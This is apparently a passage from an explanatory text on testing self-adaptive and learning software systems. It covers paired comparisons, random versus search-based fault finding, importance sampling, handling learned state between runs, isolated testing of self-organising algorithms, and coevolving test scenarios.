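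On quality, the integral strategy had the slightly better worst result, but the greedy strategy had less than half the average error. Each worst result comes from a single video, so the gap between 0.169 and 0.178 is weak evidence. Extreme value theory was also inconclusive, because the strategy more likely to do worse than its own worst result changed with the number of videos treated as extreme. Since all the strategies encoded the same videos, a tester could count the videos on which each did better. If one strategy did better on 100 of the 160, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 500.

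The traffic experiment has a similar weakness. In the worst run with adaptation, trips took 3.02 times as long as on empty roads, compared with 3.06 times in the worst run without it. Mandrioli and Maggio conclude that the strategy makes no relevant difference to traffic, but it could still help a lot on ordinary days, and they do not report the average trip times. A paired test, with the same cars and destinations in both versions, would show whether the strategy usually helps.

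### What random sampling misses

Random runs support a claim about how often something happens, but they are a poor way to find rare behaviour. If a fault appears in one run in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A search can find such a fault much sooner, as adaptive stress testing did with near-collisions, but it doesn't show how often the fault occurs.

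Eberhardinger, Anders and colleagues (2016), in *An Approach for Isolated Testing of Self-Organization Algorithms*, provide a direct comparison, although they steered the tests by hand instead of using a search. They tested software that sorts simulated power plants into groups and regroups them when the weather makes their output harder to predict. They deliberately added a fault to one sorting algorithm so that when it swapped plants between two very small or very large groups, one plant could end up in both. In 700 random test sequences, the algorithm entered a faulty state 16 times.

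The algorithm rarely swapped plants because it could also split or merge groups. Eberhardinger and colleagues therefore fixed the number of groups, which ruled out splitting and merging, and ran another 700 sequences. They found 376 faulty states, about 23 times as many as before, and the share of sequences with a detected failure rose from 2% to 30%. The 2% is an estimate for the range of conditions they sampled, whereas the 30% applies only to systems with a fixed number of groups. Steering the tests towards the fault worked this well because they knew where it was.

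### Using both kinds of test

The simplest way to combine search with random testing is to keep their results separate. The search for failures comes first, and the engineers fix what they can. The tester then draws fresh random scenarios and calculates the bound from those alone. The scenarios found by the search remain useful for checking later versions, but adding them to the N random runs would invalidate the bound.

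A tester can also sample difficult conditions more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose a search suggests that a system performs poorly in storms, which occur in 1% of real runs. The tester does 100 runs in storms and 100 in calm weather. If 40 of the storm runs fail and none of the calm ones do, the raw failure rate is 20%. Weighting each condition by its real frequency gives an estimated failure rate of 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.4%.

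The corrected figure is only as reliable as the estimate that storms make up 1% of runs. It also omits the uncertainty about calm weather, where 100 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 3%. Because calm weather makes up nearly all real use, it accounts for most of the remaining uncertainty, and more storm runs would do little to reduce that.

### When the software remembers earlier runs

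Runs are not independent if the software keeps what it learnt in the previous one. Mandrioli and Maggio mention this problem for tests on live software and suggest a delay between tests. A delay gives a backlog of requests time to clear, but it doesn't reset the weights that the Tele Assistance Service has given its providers.

One solution is to save the learned state and restore it before every run. The bound then applies to the software in that state, and the tester has to repeat the runs if later learning changes the software's behaviour. The other solution is to treat a whole period of learning as one run. For example, a tester could start 59 fresh copies, give each its own 30 days of random events and record each copy's worst day. With 95% confidence, at most 5% of new copies would have a day worse than the worst one recorded. Following one copy for 59 days would not support this claim,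 because it would give only one learning history.

Restoring the state and the random seed may not reproduce a run exactly. Eberhardinger and colleagues note that the test system must also control the order in which the program's parallel parts run, and synchronise the parts that run on different machines. Their set-up met these conditions only partly.

### Testing the self-organising part alone

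In a system with several adaptive mechanisms, one mechanism can also hide another's faults. If the sorting algorithm puts power plants into bad groups, another mechanism may adjust the plants' output until supply meets demand again. The system then passes the test despite many costly adjustments. Eberhardinger and colleagues call this error masking, and they avoid some of it by testing the algorithm on its own, with simulated surroundings in place of the other mechanisms.

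The test program changes the weather and other conditions at random, according to how likely each change is. It only checks that a grouping obeys stated rules, such as that every plant belongs to exactly one group, so it needs no list of correct answers. It checks once when the algorithm produces a grouping and again after the grouping takes effect.

Eberhardinger and colleagues added nine different faults to two sorting algorithms, one at a time. The first check detected all nine. The second missed all four faults in one algorithm, because the program that moved the plants always kept each plant in exactly one group, even if the proposal left it out. About a week of tests without added faults had produced no failures, so the added faults very probably caused the detected failures.

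Even the first check missed many errors. For one of the faults, 98% of the faulty states did not show in the proposed grouping. The algorithm compares many candidate groupings and proposes only the best, so it usually discards a faulty candidate. To catch these errors, a tester would have to check the candidates as well.

Testing a mechanism in isolation helps engineers find faults, but it doesn't measure how often the complete system fails. The failure rate in use may be lower than in the isolated test if another mechanism reliably corrects a bad grouping. It may also be higher, because the isolated test updates all the plants in step and so misses faults that depend on timing. A claim about the complete system's performance still needs random runs of that system.

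### Letting the scenarios grow with the system

Tests can also become inadequate as a learning system changes. In *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems*, Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018) argue that testing must itself become adaptive, or it might miss some of the system's behaviour. Gabor, Sedlmeier and colleagues (2020) develop this idea in *The scenario coevolution paradigm* into a method in which test scenarios become harder as the system improves. Testers keep the old scenarios to check whether the system has lost any abilities.

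In an example from Gabor and colleagues, an agent learns to produce items in a simulated factory. An evolutionary search looks for the obstacle layouts that the current agent handles worst, and the agent then trains on them. As it learns to handle them, the search has to find new ones. Gabor and colleagues compared this agent with one trained on random layouts, and scored both on 1,000 random layouts. The agent trained on the evolved layouts did better, even after they accounted for the search's computing time.

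This is another way to combine search with random sampling. The search produces the training scenarios, and the random layouts are used to score the system. Gabor and colleagues also recommend that the data for the final system test overlap as little as possible with the evolving scenarios. Otherwise the system may do well partly because it has trained on some of the test data.

Success rates on the growing set cannot be compared over time. Suppose a system solves 90 of 100 scenarios in spring. By autumn the testers have added 100 harder ones, and the system solves all the old scenarios and 60 of the new. Its success rate has fallen from 90% to 80%, although it can do everything it could before and more. To measure how much the system has improved, testers can run the spring and autumn versions on the same newly drawn random scenarios.
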